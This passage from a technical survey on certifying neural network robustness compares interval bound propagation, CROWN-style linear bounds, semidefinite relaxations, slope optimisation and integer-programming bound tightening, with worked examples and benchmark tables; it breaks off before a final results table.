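| MNIST | 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, IBP verified almost 90% of the images and CROWN about 35%, although CROWN did far more work.

Lyu and colleagues trace the problem to the lower lines. They show that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are constant, at 0 and u for an unstable ReLU on [l, u]. Because these lines have slope 0, the coefficients become zero after one step and the backward pass reduces to interval arithmetic.

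CROWN's upper line never exceeds u on the interval, so it is at least as tight as IBP's. Its lower line can be looser than IBP's when u > −l, because CROWN's area rule then picks slope 1 and the line falls to l at the left end of the interval, while IBP's stays at 0.

The example network shows how this error spreads through the recursion. Suppose the verifier breaks the ties at h1 and h2 in favour of slope 1, as the original CROWN rule does. The backward passes then give [−3, 2] for p1 and [−3, 3] for p2, while IBP gives [−1, 3] and [−2, 2]. With the new intervals, the final pass gives

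y ≤ 0.35·x1 + 0.55·x2 + 3.2

and therefore y ≤ 4.1. This is worse than the 3.75 from CROWN-IBP, and it no longer proves that y stays below 4. The more expensive intermediate bounds have made the result worse.

Using slope 0 for every unstable ReLU removes the problem. The lower line is then the same as IBP's, and the upper line is at least as tight everywhere on the interval. Lyu and colleagues call this the "tight" strategy and prove that with it, CROWN, LBP and both hybrids are never looser than IBP. They tested the cheaper methods on a large CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, with ε = 8/255. The table gives the share of images that each method failed to verify:

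| Method | Slope chosen by area | Slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 70.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | 69.98% |

The bounds themselves differ even more. The average lower bound on the margin between the correct class and the others was 2.13 for both IBP and LBP with slope 0, but about −246,000 for LBP with slopes chosen by area. LBP uses its own lines to compute every layer's intervals, so bad lines in one layer widen the intervals for the next. CROWN-IBP avoids this feedback by taking its intervals from IBP, which is consistent with its much smaller loss.

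The problem is so severe on these networks because IBP training adjusts the weights to make the bound from constant lines as tight as possible, without also optimizing for tight bounds with slope 1.

Even with slope 0, the gain over IBP was only about 0.1 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the dead neurons, whose lines are the same in every method. Their results with leaky ReLU support this explanation. Leaky ReLU had a slope of 0.01 below zero in their test, so a neuron with a negative pre-activation still passes on a little of the signal. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP and leaky ReLU, with ε = 2/255, CROWN-LBP reduced the share of unverified images from 52.02% to 47.26%.

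On the normally trained MNIST classifier, choosing slopes by area usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0. To limit the effect of a bad choice, a verifier can also run IBP, which takes little extra computation, and keep the tighter bounds for each hidden neuron. In the example with slope 1, this restores the intervals [−1, 2] for p1 and [−2, 2] for p2, and the final pass again gives y ≤ 3.5.

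## How much tight intermediate bounds gain, and what they cannot fix

In the example network, the recursive procedure narrowed the interval for p1 from [−1, 3] to [−1, 2], which lowered the bound on y from 3.75 to 3.5. The true range of p1 is [−1, 1]. On that interval, the upper line for ReLU(p1) is 0.5·p1 + 0.5, and the final pass goes as follows:

1. y ≤ 0.5·p1 + 0.5·p2 + 1.5
2. Substituting p1 and p2 gives a1 + 1, because the two contributions to a2 cancel.
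3. The upper line for a1 gives 0.5·h1 + 2.
4. Substituting h1 gives y ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2.

The maximum is 3, which is exact. Only p1's interval has changed, but the error from a2 has disappeared too, because a2 now has coefficient 0.

More generally, if the proven upper limit on p1 is u ≥ 1, the line has slope s = u/(u + 1) and the final bound is 3s + 1.5. Lowering u from 3 to 2 reduces the final bound by 0.25, and lowering u from 2 to 1 reduces it by twice as much, 0.5.

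### How looseness compounds

In a deeper network, the bound on y would itself be an intermediate bound. Suppose a third hidden layer contains a neuron with pre-activation q = y − 3.2. Since y never exceeds 3, q is always negative and the neuron always outputs 0. Whether the verifier can prove this depends on the interval it found for p1 one layer earlier:

| Interval for p1 | Upper bound on y | Interval for q | Relaxation of ReLU(q) |
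|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3] | 3.75 | [−3.2, 0.55] | Unstable |
| [−1, 2] | 3.5 | [−3.2, 0.3] | Unstable |
| [−1, 1] | 3 | [−3.2, −0.2] | Exact, always 0 |

If the next layer multiplies ReLU(q) by 10, this neuron contributes 5.5, 3 or 0 to the upper limit there, and the correct value is 0. An excess of 1 in the upper limit on p1 grows to an excess of 3 two layers later.

Throughout a network, wide intervals loosen the linear bounds, which in turn widen the intervals at later layers, and large weights amplify the error. Salman and colleagues point out that the recursion loses some tightness at every layer. This can be a serious problem for very deep networks and for recurrent ones, which apply the same layers at every time step.

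The growth rate varies from network to network. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) studies a procedure that computes an IBP interval and an interval from linear bounds for each neuron and keeps their intersection. It relates the remaining gap to the weights, layer sizes and depth, and concludes that tightness can depend heavily on the trained network. A method's results on one network are therefore a poor guide to its results on another.

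### When a narrower interval gives a worse bound

With the triangle relaxation, narrowing an interval never loosens the resulting bound. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph over the interval, so a narrower interval gives a triangle inside the old one, and the linear program then optimizes over a subset of its previous region.

A verifier that keeps one lower line per neuron doesn't have this guarantee, because its rule for choosing the slope can jump. Take a ReLU with pre-activation in [−2, 1.9], and suppose the verifier tightens the interval to [−1.8, 1.9]. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope that gives the smaller area:

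| Interval | Slope chosen | Area between the lines | Lower bound on the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 1.9] | 0 | 3.71 | 0 |
| [−1.8, 1.9] | 1 | 3.33 | −1.8 |

The area has shrunk by about 10%, as the rule is designed to achieve, but the lower bound on the ReLU's output has fallen from 0 to −1.8. If a neuron in the next layer has pre-activation 5a + 1, where a is this output, its lower limit falls from 1 to −8, so tightening the earlier interval has made a stable neuron unstable.

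The loss comes from the choice of slope, so the verifier can avoid it by keeping slope 0 after the update, or by computing the bound with both slopes and keeping the better result.

### Solving every subproblem exactly

Since fast methods make these compromises at every layer, one would like to know how much better the bounds could be without them. Salman and colleagues measured this in 2019 by comparing three ways to verify the same ReLU networks:

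- LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's backward pass for the hidden layers and for the output.
- LP-LAST takes the same intermediate bounds but solves the final linear program, with the triangle relaxation, exactly.
- LP-ALL also solves a linear program for the lower and upper limit of every hidden neuron.

LP-ALL is far too slow for practical use. By the paper's estimate, a network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 100,000 linear programs for ten images, which at 10 seconds each would take about 11 days on a single processor. The whole study took around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 CPU-years.

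For each of ten MNIST images, they searched for the certified radius, the largest ε for which a method can prove that the label doesn't change. PGD gave an upper limit on the true radius by finding a misclassified image. The table shows averages in thousandths:

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | Normal | 14.19 | 15.11 | 15.83 | 28.14 |
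| 9 hidden layers of 100 | Normal | 11.35 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 31.37 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 | Normal | 12.64 | 13.27 | 16.84 | 45.84 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 | On PGD images | 20.77 | 21.99 | 28.50 | 129.45 |
| 4 convolutional layers | Normal | 6.12 | 6.42 | 8.76 | 43.32 |
| 9 hidden layers of 100 | Wong and Kolter's method | 68.25 | 71.51 | 73.96 | 103.87 |

In deep networks, most of the gain comes from tightening the bounds on the hidden layers. On the normally trained network with nine layers of 500 neurons, solving every linear program exactly raised the radius by 33%, while solving only the last one exactly raised it by 5%. With two hidden layers, the total gain was 12%, and more than half of it came from the last linear program. This is consistent with looseness compounding from layer to layer.

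The small differences are approximate because, to save time, the search for LP-LAST and LP-ALL had a tolerance of 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius. Several of the gains from LP-LAST are almost exactly 5%. The averages also cover only ten images. But the 33% gain is well above the tolerance, and the other deep networks without Wong and Kolter's training show gains of 25% to 43%.

Even so, LP-ALL closed only about an eighth of the gap between LP-GREEDY and PGD on the network with nine layers of 500. A weak attack could account for part of the remaining gap. To check this, Salman and colleagues also ran an exact mixed-integer solver, which represents the phase of each unstable ReLU by a variable that is either 0 or 1. They gave it up to an hour per problem on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The next table shows the share of test images that are misclassified somewhere in the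 region, or the share that a method failed to prove safe:

| Training | ε | True share, from the exact solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On PGD images | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The first two rows give a range because the solver ran out of time on some images. On the normally trained network, at least 12.9% of all images were safe but LP-ALL failed to verify them, so most of the gap there comes from the relaxation rather than a weak attack. For the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the difference is under 3 percentage points because training had already adapted the weights to this kind of bound.

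### Better intervals or a better last step

Salman and colleagues took all their fast bounds from Wong and Kolter's method. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared intermediate bounds from that method, from CROWN, and from CROWN with numerically optimised slopes in all layers, while still solving the last linear program exactly.

The test covered 200 images for each of seven convolutional networks, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of images verified on four of these networks. Its last column gives the result of the optimised backward pass on its own, without a linear program:

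| Network | PGD limit | LP, Wong and Kolter's bounds | LP, CROWN bounds | LP, optimised bounds | Optimised CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 76.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 50.0% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 65.0% | 14.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 19.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The last two columns match on all seven networks. Once the slopes and intervals were good enough, solving the final program exactly didn't raise the share of images verified by even one percentage point. On CNN-B-Adv, the exact solution took 977 seconds per image, and the optimised backward pass took 5.5.

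Tighter intermediate bounds made a large difference on some networks and almost none on others. On the MNIST network, they raised the share of inputs verified from 0.5% to 14.0% with the same final program. On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, they added one percentage point. In every case, the verified share remained far below the PGD limit.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues also proved a limit on what can be achieved by any method that uses an interval for each pre-activation to enclose the activation function σ between a convex function below it and a concave function above it. The tightest choice is the greatest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it. For a ReLU, these enclose the triangle.

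Any other choice of bounding functions allows every point that the tightest functions allow, and possibly more. So for given intermediate bounds, no method that uses such functions can do better than an exact solution with the tightest ones. This limit applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and linear programs with the triangle relaxation.

One might hope to get around the limit by not relaxing the activation functions at all. A dual method can start from the original problem, attach a multiplier to each of the network's equations and optimise the multipliers. The triangle never appears in this method. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound of this kind is still the same:

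best dual bound for the original problem = best bound with the tightest relaxation ≤ true minimum

The reason is that fixed multipliers split the problem into separate parts. For each neuron, the method has to minimise

μz − λσ(z) over z in [l, u]

where μ and λ are the multipliers. This expression is linear in the pair (z, σ(z)). A linear function has the same minimum over a graph as over the smallest convex region containing the graph. For a ReLU, that region is the triangle, so the dual method has in effect relaxed the ReLU after all.

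The theorem has two technical assumptions. The convex and concave functions must have bounded steepness on the interval, which ensures that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value. The layers must also be "non-interactive", meaning that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer depend on the same pre-activation. ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and max pooling over non-overlapping groups satisfy this second condition, but softmax doesn't, because each of its outputs depends on every pre-activation.

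The limit also depends on where the intermediate bounds come from, as the example network shows. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both h1 and h2 equal 1, and the triangle relaxations allow a1 and a2 to be as large as 1.5 each. A linear program for p1 = a1 + a2 − 1 therefore returns an upper bound of 2, the same as the backward pass, although the true value at this input is 1. With that bound, the final linear program gives y ≤ 3.5, so LP-ALL can't improve on CROWN with slope 0 here. But if another method supplies the exact interval [−1, 1] for p1, a single backward pass gives y ≤ 3.

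Wang and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver to compute some of the intermediate bounds for four small MNIST networks, which took 80% of the time budget. They found that the tighter bounds helped but didn't report how much, and they note that the approach is not practical for much larger networks.

### Bounding neurons together

The triangles give a limit of 2 for p1 because they treat h1 and h2 as independent. As separate intervals, [−2, 2] and [−2, 2] allow every point in a square, including h1 = h2 = 2. But h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, so

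|h1| + |h2| = 2·max(|x1|, |x2|) ≤ 2

The pair (h1, h2) therefore stays in a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which has half the area of the square. On this diamond,

a1 + a2 ≤ (h1 + h2)/2 + 1

The two sides are equal at all four corners. Since the left side is convex and the right side is linear, the inequality also holds everywhere between the corners. The two separate upper lines add up to (h1 + h2)/2 + 2, so the joint bound is lower by 1 at every point. The joint bound gives p1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, which is exact.

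A second approach bounds each ReLU together with the linear layer that feeds it. For a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), the usual upper line is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1. The bound a1 ≤ x2 + 1 is also valid because x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1. Similarly, a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding these bounds on a1 and a2 gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2 and again p1 ≤ 1. The barrier doesn't apply because neither bound is a function of the pre-activation alone.

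Wang and colleagues compare three verifiers that use such ideas. kPoly and PRIMA add linear constraints on several ReLUs at once, while OptC2V relaxes each ReLU together with its linear layer. The table shows the share of 1,000 images that each method verified:

| Network | PGD limit | CROWN or DeepPoly | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 5 × 100 | 84.2% | 16.0% | 44.1% | 42.9% | 51.0% |
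| MNIST, small convolutional | 73.2% | 15.8% | 34.7% | 43.6% | 59.8% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 80.4% | 71.1% | 73.6% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 48.1% | 35.9% | 39.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |

On the small convolutional MNIST network, PRIMA verified almost four times as many images as CROWN or DeepPoly. The gains were much smaller where the simpler methods already came close to the PGD limit. Because of its extra constraints, PRIMA needed 159 seconds per image on the fully connected network, compared with 0.7 seconds for the simpler methods. Branch and bound with the simple relaxation verified more images than PRIMA on all four networks.

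Semidefinite programming links neurons differently, through products of their variables. It writes a pre-activation as z = v − w, where v = ReLU(z) and w = ReLU(−z). The conditions v ≥ 0, w ≥ 0 and vw = 0 then describe the ReLU exactly. Because the last condition contains a product, the relaxation replaces products of variables with the entries of a matrix. It requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, a property that every matrix of actual products has. The entries for products of different neurons record how those neurons vary together.

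The computation needed to solve such a program grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. SDP-FO, a version designed for GPUs, verified 43.4% of the images on the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv, compared with 14.0% for the best linear program, but it needed more than 20 hours per image. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than a semidefinite one when a layer has only one neuron, because there are then no relationships within the layer to exploit. On one CIFAR-10 network, SDP-FO verified 40.0% of the images and the linear program 42.0%, although convergence problems may have contributed to this difference.

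Tighter intervals can help these methods too. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) describe activation functions with quadratic inequalities and combine these in a semidefinite program. For tanh, they fit candidate inequalities to sample points, then prove that each one holds on the whole interval. For ReLU, they instead couple neurons in blocks and tighten the bounds on each neuron's input and output, because exact quadratic conditions for a single ReLU already exist.

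### SDP-CROWN

Relationships between neurons matter especially when the input varies within an ℓ2 ball. The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n·ρ from the centre. If a verifier builds its lines from separate intervals, the lines must be valid at these corners too.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, use a semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds that only have to hold on the ball. The resulting bounds fit into the ordinary backward pass. Let c be the coefficients of a layer's ReLUs in a lower-bound pass, and let the vector of pre-activations z lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. Then for any vector of slopes g and any λ > 0,

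c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½(λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ)

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length and φ has the entries

φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0)

The verifier can take the slopes g from α-CROWN and search for the λ that gives the best bound. This adds only one parameter per layer, while a full semidefinite relaxation needs on the order of n² for a layer of n neurons.

If the centre is zero, φ doesn't depend on λ, and the best choice is λ = ‖φ‖/ρ. The bound becomes

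c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ρ‖φ‖

Treating the neurons separately on the surrounding box replaces the Euclidean length in the expression with the sum of the absolute values |φ_i|. This sum can be up to √n times as large, which gives the paper's factor of √n.

For example, let 100 pre-activations lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero, and suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on the sum of their ReLUs. This corresponds to c_i = −1, and the usual upper line has slope 1/2, so g_i = −1/2 and φ_i = −1/2. The two bounds are:

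| Method | Upper bound on the sum of the ReLUs | Maximum over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | Half the sum of the pre-activations, plus 50 | 55 |
| SDP-CROWN | Half the sum of the pre-activations, plus 5 | 10 |

The sum of the pre-activations is at most 10 on the ball, which gives the values in the last column. The true maximum is also 10, reached when every pre-activation is 0.1. Both methods concretise over the ball, so their results differ only because their lines had to be valid on different regions.

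Chiu and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with nine layers, about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The method verified 63.5% of the images in 73 seconds each. α-CROWN verified 2.5%, and two methods that add branch and bound or further constraints verified 5.0% and 6.0%.

A much simpler method, which multiplies together the layers' Lipschitz constants (limits on how much each layer can stretch a change in its input), verified 47.5% of the images in almost no time. SDP-CROWN verified another 16 percentage points, so most of its advantage over α-CROWN required only a method that works with Euclidean lengths.

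### Affine-Image Propagation

Lipschitz constants are this informative only for some networks. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that SDP-CROWN works well on networks whose training keeps these constants small, but can become loose on others. They attribute this looseness to the shape of the regions SDP-CROWN uses.

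A weight matrix generally turns a ball into a stretched and rotated ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses it in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, and this can be much larger. Take two pre-activations

- z1 = x1 + 0.1·x2
- z2 = x1 − 0.1·x2

with (x1, x2) in the unit disc. They are almost equal, since z1 − z2 = 0.2·x2 is never larger than 0.2 in size. Their true region is a thin ellipse along the diagonal. SDP-CROWN's formula encloses it in a circle of radius 1.41, which is ten times as wide in the narrow direction. The box from the separate intervals has corners at distance 1.42, so intersecting it with the circle removes almost nothing.

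The loose region affects any later neuron that subtracts one ReLU from the other. ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) can't exceed 0.2, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. But over the intersection of the box and the circle, z1 can be 1 while z2 is 0, so the difference can reach 1.

The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the equation z = Wx + b as a constraint in addition to the interval and the ellipsoid. If the input region is an ellipsoid, this describes the first layer's possible pre-activations exactly. In later layers, x ranges over an approximation of the previous layer's outputs, so errors from earlier layers carry over.

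Chiu and colleagues distinguish this geometric loss, which comes from using too large a region, from functional loss, which comes from choosing poor linear bounds on that region. At a single layer, α-CROWN has only geometric loss, because for any coefficients, some choice of slopes gives the exact minimum over the box. SDP-CROWN uses a smaller region but inherits its slopes from α-CROWN, and those slopes may keep the bounds from getting tighter. For instance, an upper line with slope u/(u − l) may already touch the graph at a point inside the smaller region, so it can't move down without changing its slope. The new method therefore optimises the slopes as well as the offsets.

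Using the affine constraint directly would require a large, dense semidefinite condition. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that is easier to check, which compares each diagonal entry of a rescaled matrix with the other entries in its row. Any bound that satisfies the stricter condition is still sound. In convolutional networks, a GPU can evaluate the condition without building the full matrices.

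This efficiency also matters for the hidden layers. Semidefinite relaxations need tight intermediate bounds to work well on deep networks, but earlier semidefinite verifiers required too much computation to calculate those bounds with the same relaxation. Affine-image SDP-CROWN keeps the layer-by-layer recursion, so it can use its tighter regions for the hidden neurons as well as the output.

On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation, the method improved verified accuracy over the previous best methods by 17% to 57.5%, and by 27% to 63.5% when combined with branch and bound.

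## Tightening intermediate bounds by optimisation

The methods described so far choose the slope α of each lower line by a fixed rule. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the slopes that give the tightest bound. α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Complete*, does this with gradients. The search can also tighten the intermediate bounds, because the backward passes that compute them have their own adjustable slopes.

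### Searching for the best slopes

For given slopes, the backward pass produces a linear function L(x, α) that lies below the output everywhere in the region. Concretisation then takes its minimum over x. The verifier wants the slopes that make this minimum as high as possible:

lower bound = max over α of min over x of L(x, α), with every slope in [0, 1]

For an upper bound, the maximum and minimum are swapped. The formula published by Xu and colleagues takes a minimum over α for the lower bound and a maximum for the upper bound, which would select the worst slopes. Wang and colleagues give the correct formula for the lower bound.

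The minimum over x has a closed form when x ranges over a box or a ball, so the bound is an explicit function of the slopes, and deep learning software can differentiate it automatically. The search uses projected gradient ascent, where each step moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, then resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint.

Take one ReLU with output a and pre-activation z in [−1, 3], and suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on a − z/2. Replacing a by αz gives (α − 1/2)z. The derivative of the bound with respect to α is the value of z at the worst point. Starting from slope 0 with a step size of 0.1, the search goes as follows:

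| Step | Slope α | Worst z | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Any | 0 |

After three steps the bound is exact. The area rule would have picked slope 1 and given −0.5.

At any positive slope, the line is lowest at z = −1, so optimising the lower bound on a reduces the slope to 0. The slope can't go below 0, because a slope of −0.1, for example, would put the line at height 0.1 at z = −1, above the ReLU.

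The verifier can stop the search at any point, because the current slopes always give a sound bound. Xu and colleagues use 100 steps for the first bound on a problem and at most 10 for each later subproblem. Wang and colleagues use 20 steps of the Adam optimiser. Xu and colleagues say the search can be one or two orders of magnitude faster on a GPU than solving a linear program.

### Optimising the slopes in earlier passes

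If the intermediate bounds stay fixed, even the best slopes give only the same bound as the linear program with the triangle relaxation. The example network shows why it helps to optimise the slopes in the intermediate passes too.

With slope 1 everywhere, the intermediate bounds are [−3, 2] for p1 and [−3, 3] for p2, and y is at most 4.1. The final pass reaches 0.9·a1 − 0.1·a2 + 2.3, where only a2 needs a lower line. With slope α for that line,

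y ≤ (0.45 − 0.1α)·x1 + (0.45 + 0.1α)·x2 + 3.2

Both coefficients are positive and add up to 0.9 for every α, so the maximum is always 4.1. A linear program on the same intervals does no better. At x1 = x2 = 1, the triangles allow a1 = 2 and a2 = 0, which gives p1 = 1 and p2 = 2. The upper lines then allow 1.6 for ReLU(p1) and 2.5 for ReLU(p2), which add up to 4.1.

Now let the passes for p1 and p2 use a common slope s for h1 and h2. They give

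- p1 in [−1 − 2s, 2]
- p2 in [−m, m], where m is the larger of 2 and 1 + 2s

For s between 1/2 and 1, the final bound is

y ≤ s + 1.5 + 4(1 + s)/(3 + 2s)

and for s below 1/2 it stays at 3.5. At s = 1 the derivative is 1.16, so lowering s tightens the bound. With a step size of 0.25, s moves from 1 to 0.71 and then to 0.41, and the bound on y falls from 4.1 to 3.76 and then to 3.5.

The search can't get below 3.5 here. The upper limit of 2 on p1 comes entirely from upper lines, so no choice of slopes changes it.

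A linear program can't adjust the intervals in this way, because the limits l and u appear in the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) and treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. α-CROWN computes l and u from the slopes in earlier layers and differentiates through them using the chain rule. The joint problem is not convex, so the search may miss the best slopes, but the bounds it finds are still sound.

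Xu and colleagues plot an example of the same pattern. A linear program using unoptimised intermediate bounds was at first much tighter than the backward pass, but the backward pass soon became tighter as the slopes improved. A new linear program using the optimised intervals was slightly tighter than the backward pass.

They also measured how much the optimised slopes speed up complete verification. The table gives average seconds per problem on CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour. All four versions use branch and bound, and the two parallel ones bound many subproblems at once on a GPU:

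| Problems | Linear programs | Fixed slopes, parallel | Optimised slopes, one at a time | Optimised slopes, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide network | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

Although each parallel pass is fast, the passes with fixed slopes were slightly slower overall than linear programs because their bounds were too loose. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of better intermediate bounds from that of better slopes in the final pass.

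### Why exact linear programs for every neuron remain a limit

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) points out that α-CROWN can't do better than solving a linear program for every neuron. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that α-CROWN can beat a linear program, because they compared it with a single program for the output, built on intervals from a method that takes less computation. In the example network, that single program gives 4.1, while α-CROWN and linear programs for every neuron both give 3.5.

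The limit follows by induction over the layers. In the first hidden layer, both methods give the same exact intervals. Suppose that in all layers before layer k, each interval from the linear programs lies inside the corresponding α-CROWN interval. For a neuron in layer k:

1. Whatever slopes it uses, α-CROWN's bound is no tighter than the linear program built on α-CROWN's own intervals, because each choice of slopes is a feasible solution of that program's dual.
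2. Replacing those intervals with the narrower ones shrinks every triangle, which can only tighten the program's answer.

So the linear-programming interval also lies inside the α-CROWN interval in layer k. The same two steps apply to the output.

Zhao and colleagues add that α-CROWN reaches this limit if the search finds the best slopes and each bound has its own set of slopes, but in practice either condition may fail.

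### Separate or shared slopes

The best slope for a neuron depends on the bound the verifier is computing, so using the same slope for several bounds can loosen them. For a = ReLU(z) with z in [−1, 3], slope 0 gives the exact lower bound on a, and slope 1 gives the exact lower bound on a − z. Both bounds are 0. If they have to share a slope, 3/4 maximises the smaller of the two, and both become −0.75.

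Separate slopes take up a lot of memory, because every target neuron needs two slopes, one for each of its limits, for every unstable neuron in the layers before it. The table shows the totals for ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, all unstable, at four bytes per slope. L is the number of layers and n is the number of neurons per layer:

| Arrangement | Order | Number of slopes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
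| Separate slopes for every target neuron | L²n² | 90 million | 360 MB |
| Shared by all target neurons in a layer | L²n | 90,000 | 0.36 MB |
| One slope per neuron for all passes | Ln | 10,000 | 0.04 MB |

Xu and colleagues used one slope per neuron for all passes. Wang and colleagues share slopes only among target neurons in the same layer, and attribute their tighter bounds to this extra freedom. They consider that giving each target neuron its own slopes would create too many to optimise efficiently.

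Joint optimisation also takes time, because every step recomputes the intermediate bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that existing tools therefore optimise these bounds once at the start, then keep them fixed and optimise only the final layer's bound.

### Linear and integer programs for hidden neurons

A verifier can use optimization-based bound tightening (OBBT), which finds the minimum and maximum of each hidden pre-activation with a solver instead of searching for slopes. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) explains that the linear-programming version, which Salman and colleagues tested as LP-ALL, scales badly to deep and large networks. The programs for later layers are larger because they include all the earlier layers.

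For p1 in the example network, the linear program still gives an upper limit of 2. A mixed-integer program gives the exact limit, 1. It adds a variable δ to each unstable neuron, which must be 0 or 1, and imposes

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, these constraints force a = 0 and z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, they force a = z and z ≥ 0. Together, the two cases describe the ReLU exactly. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would reduce to the triangle relaxation. The linear program reaches p1 = 2 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 by setting both δ to 0.75 and both ReLU outputs to 1.5. With whole numbers, only four cases remain:

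| δ for h1 | δ for h2 | p1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2·x1 − 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | x1 − x2 − 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With this limit, the final backward pass gives the exact bound of 3 on y, as before. Solvers can usually rule out many cases together, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

α,β-CROWN, the winning entry in the 2021 verification competition, combined both approaches. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that, on networks where integer programs ran relatively fast, the verifier used them for as many intermediate bounds as the time limit allowed. It ran them on CPUs and computed the remaining bounds with α-CROWN on a GPU. The team didn't use linear programs for tightening because α-CROWN can already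 beat a typical linear-programming verifier.

This entry required the commercial solver Gurobi on four of the competition's benchmarks, including fully connected MNIST networks with two to six layers of 256 neurons. The team found integer programming helpful on some benchmarks even though the competition's GPU machine had weak CPUs. The entry scored 779 points and the runner-up 701, but these totals don't show how much the integer programs contributed.

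### Rolling-horizon bound tightening

Integer programs become harder to solve as they include more layers, so Zhao and colleagues include only a few layers at a time. To bound a neuron, they start a few layers earlier, from intervals they have already computed, and represent the ReLUs in between exactly. They then move this window forward by one layer and use the new intervals in the next set of programs. The maximum number of layers in the window is its horizon. With a horizon of 2, the bounds for layer 4 start from intervals for the outputs of layer 2.

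The bounds are sound because the starting intervals contain every possible value. However, the program loses all relationships between the values where the window starts, and how much this loosens the bound depends on the neuron. In the example network, a window that starts from the intervals [0, 2] for a1 and a2 gives p1 ≤ 3, which is no better than IBP. For y, the same intervals give the exact bound of 3, because y equals 2·a1 − 1 where both p1 and p2 are positive.

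To limit running time, the solver stops as soon as it proves that a ReLU is stable, since a tighter interval wouldn't improve that ReLU's relaxation. It also stops after 30 seconds and returns the best bound proved so far.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 85 problems from the competition's fully connected MNIST benchmark. After tightening the intermediate bounds, they gave each problem to an integer-programming solver, with a total limit of 20 minutes. A problem counts as solved if the solver finds a proof or a counterexample. The table gives averages per problem, except in the column for problems solved:

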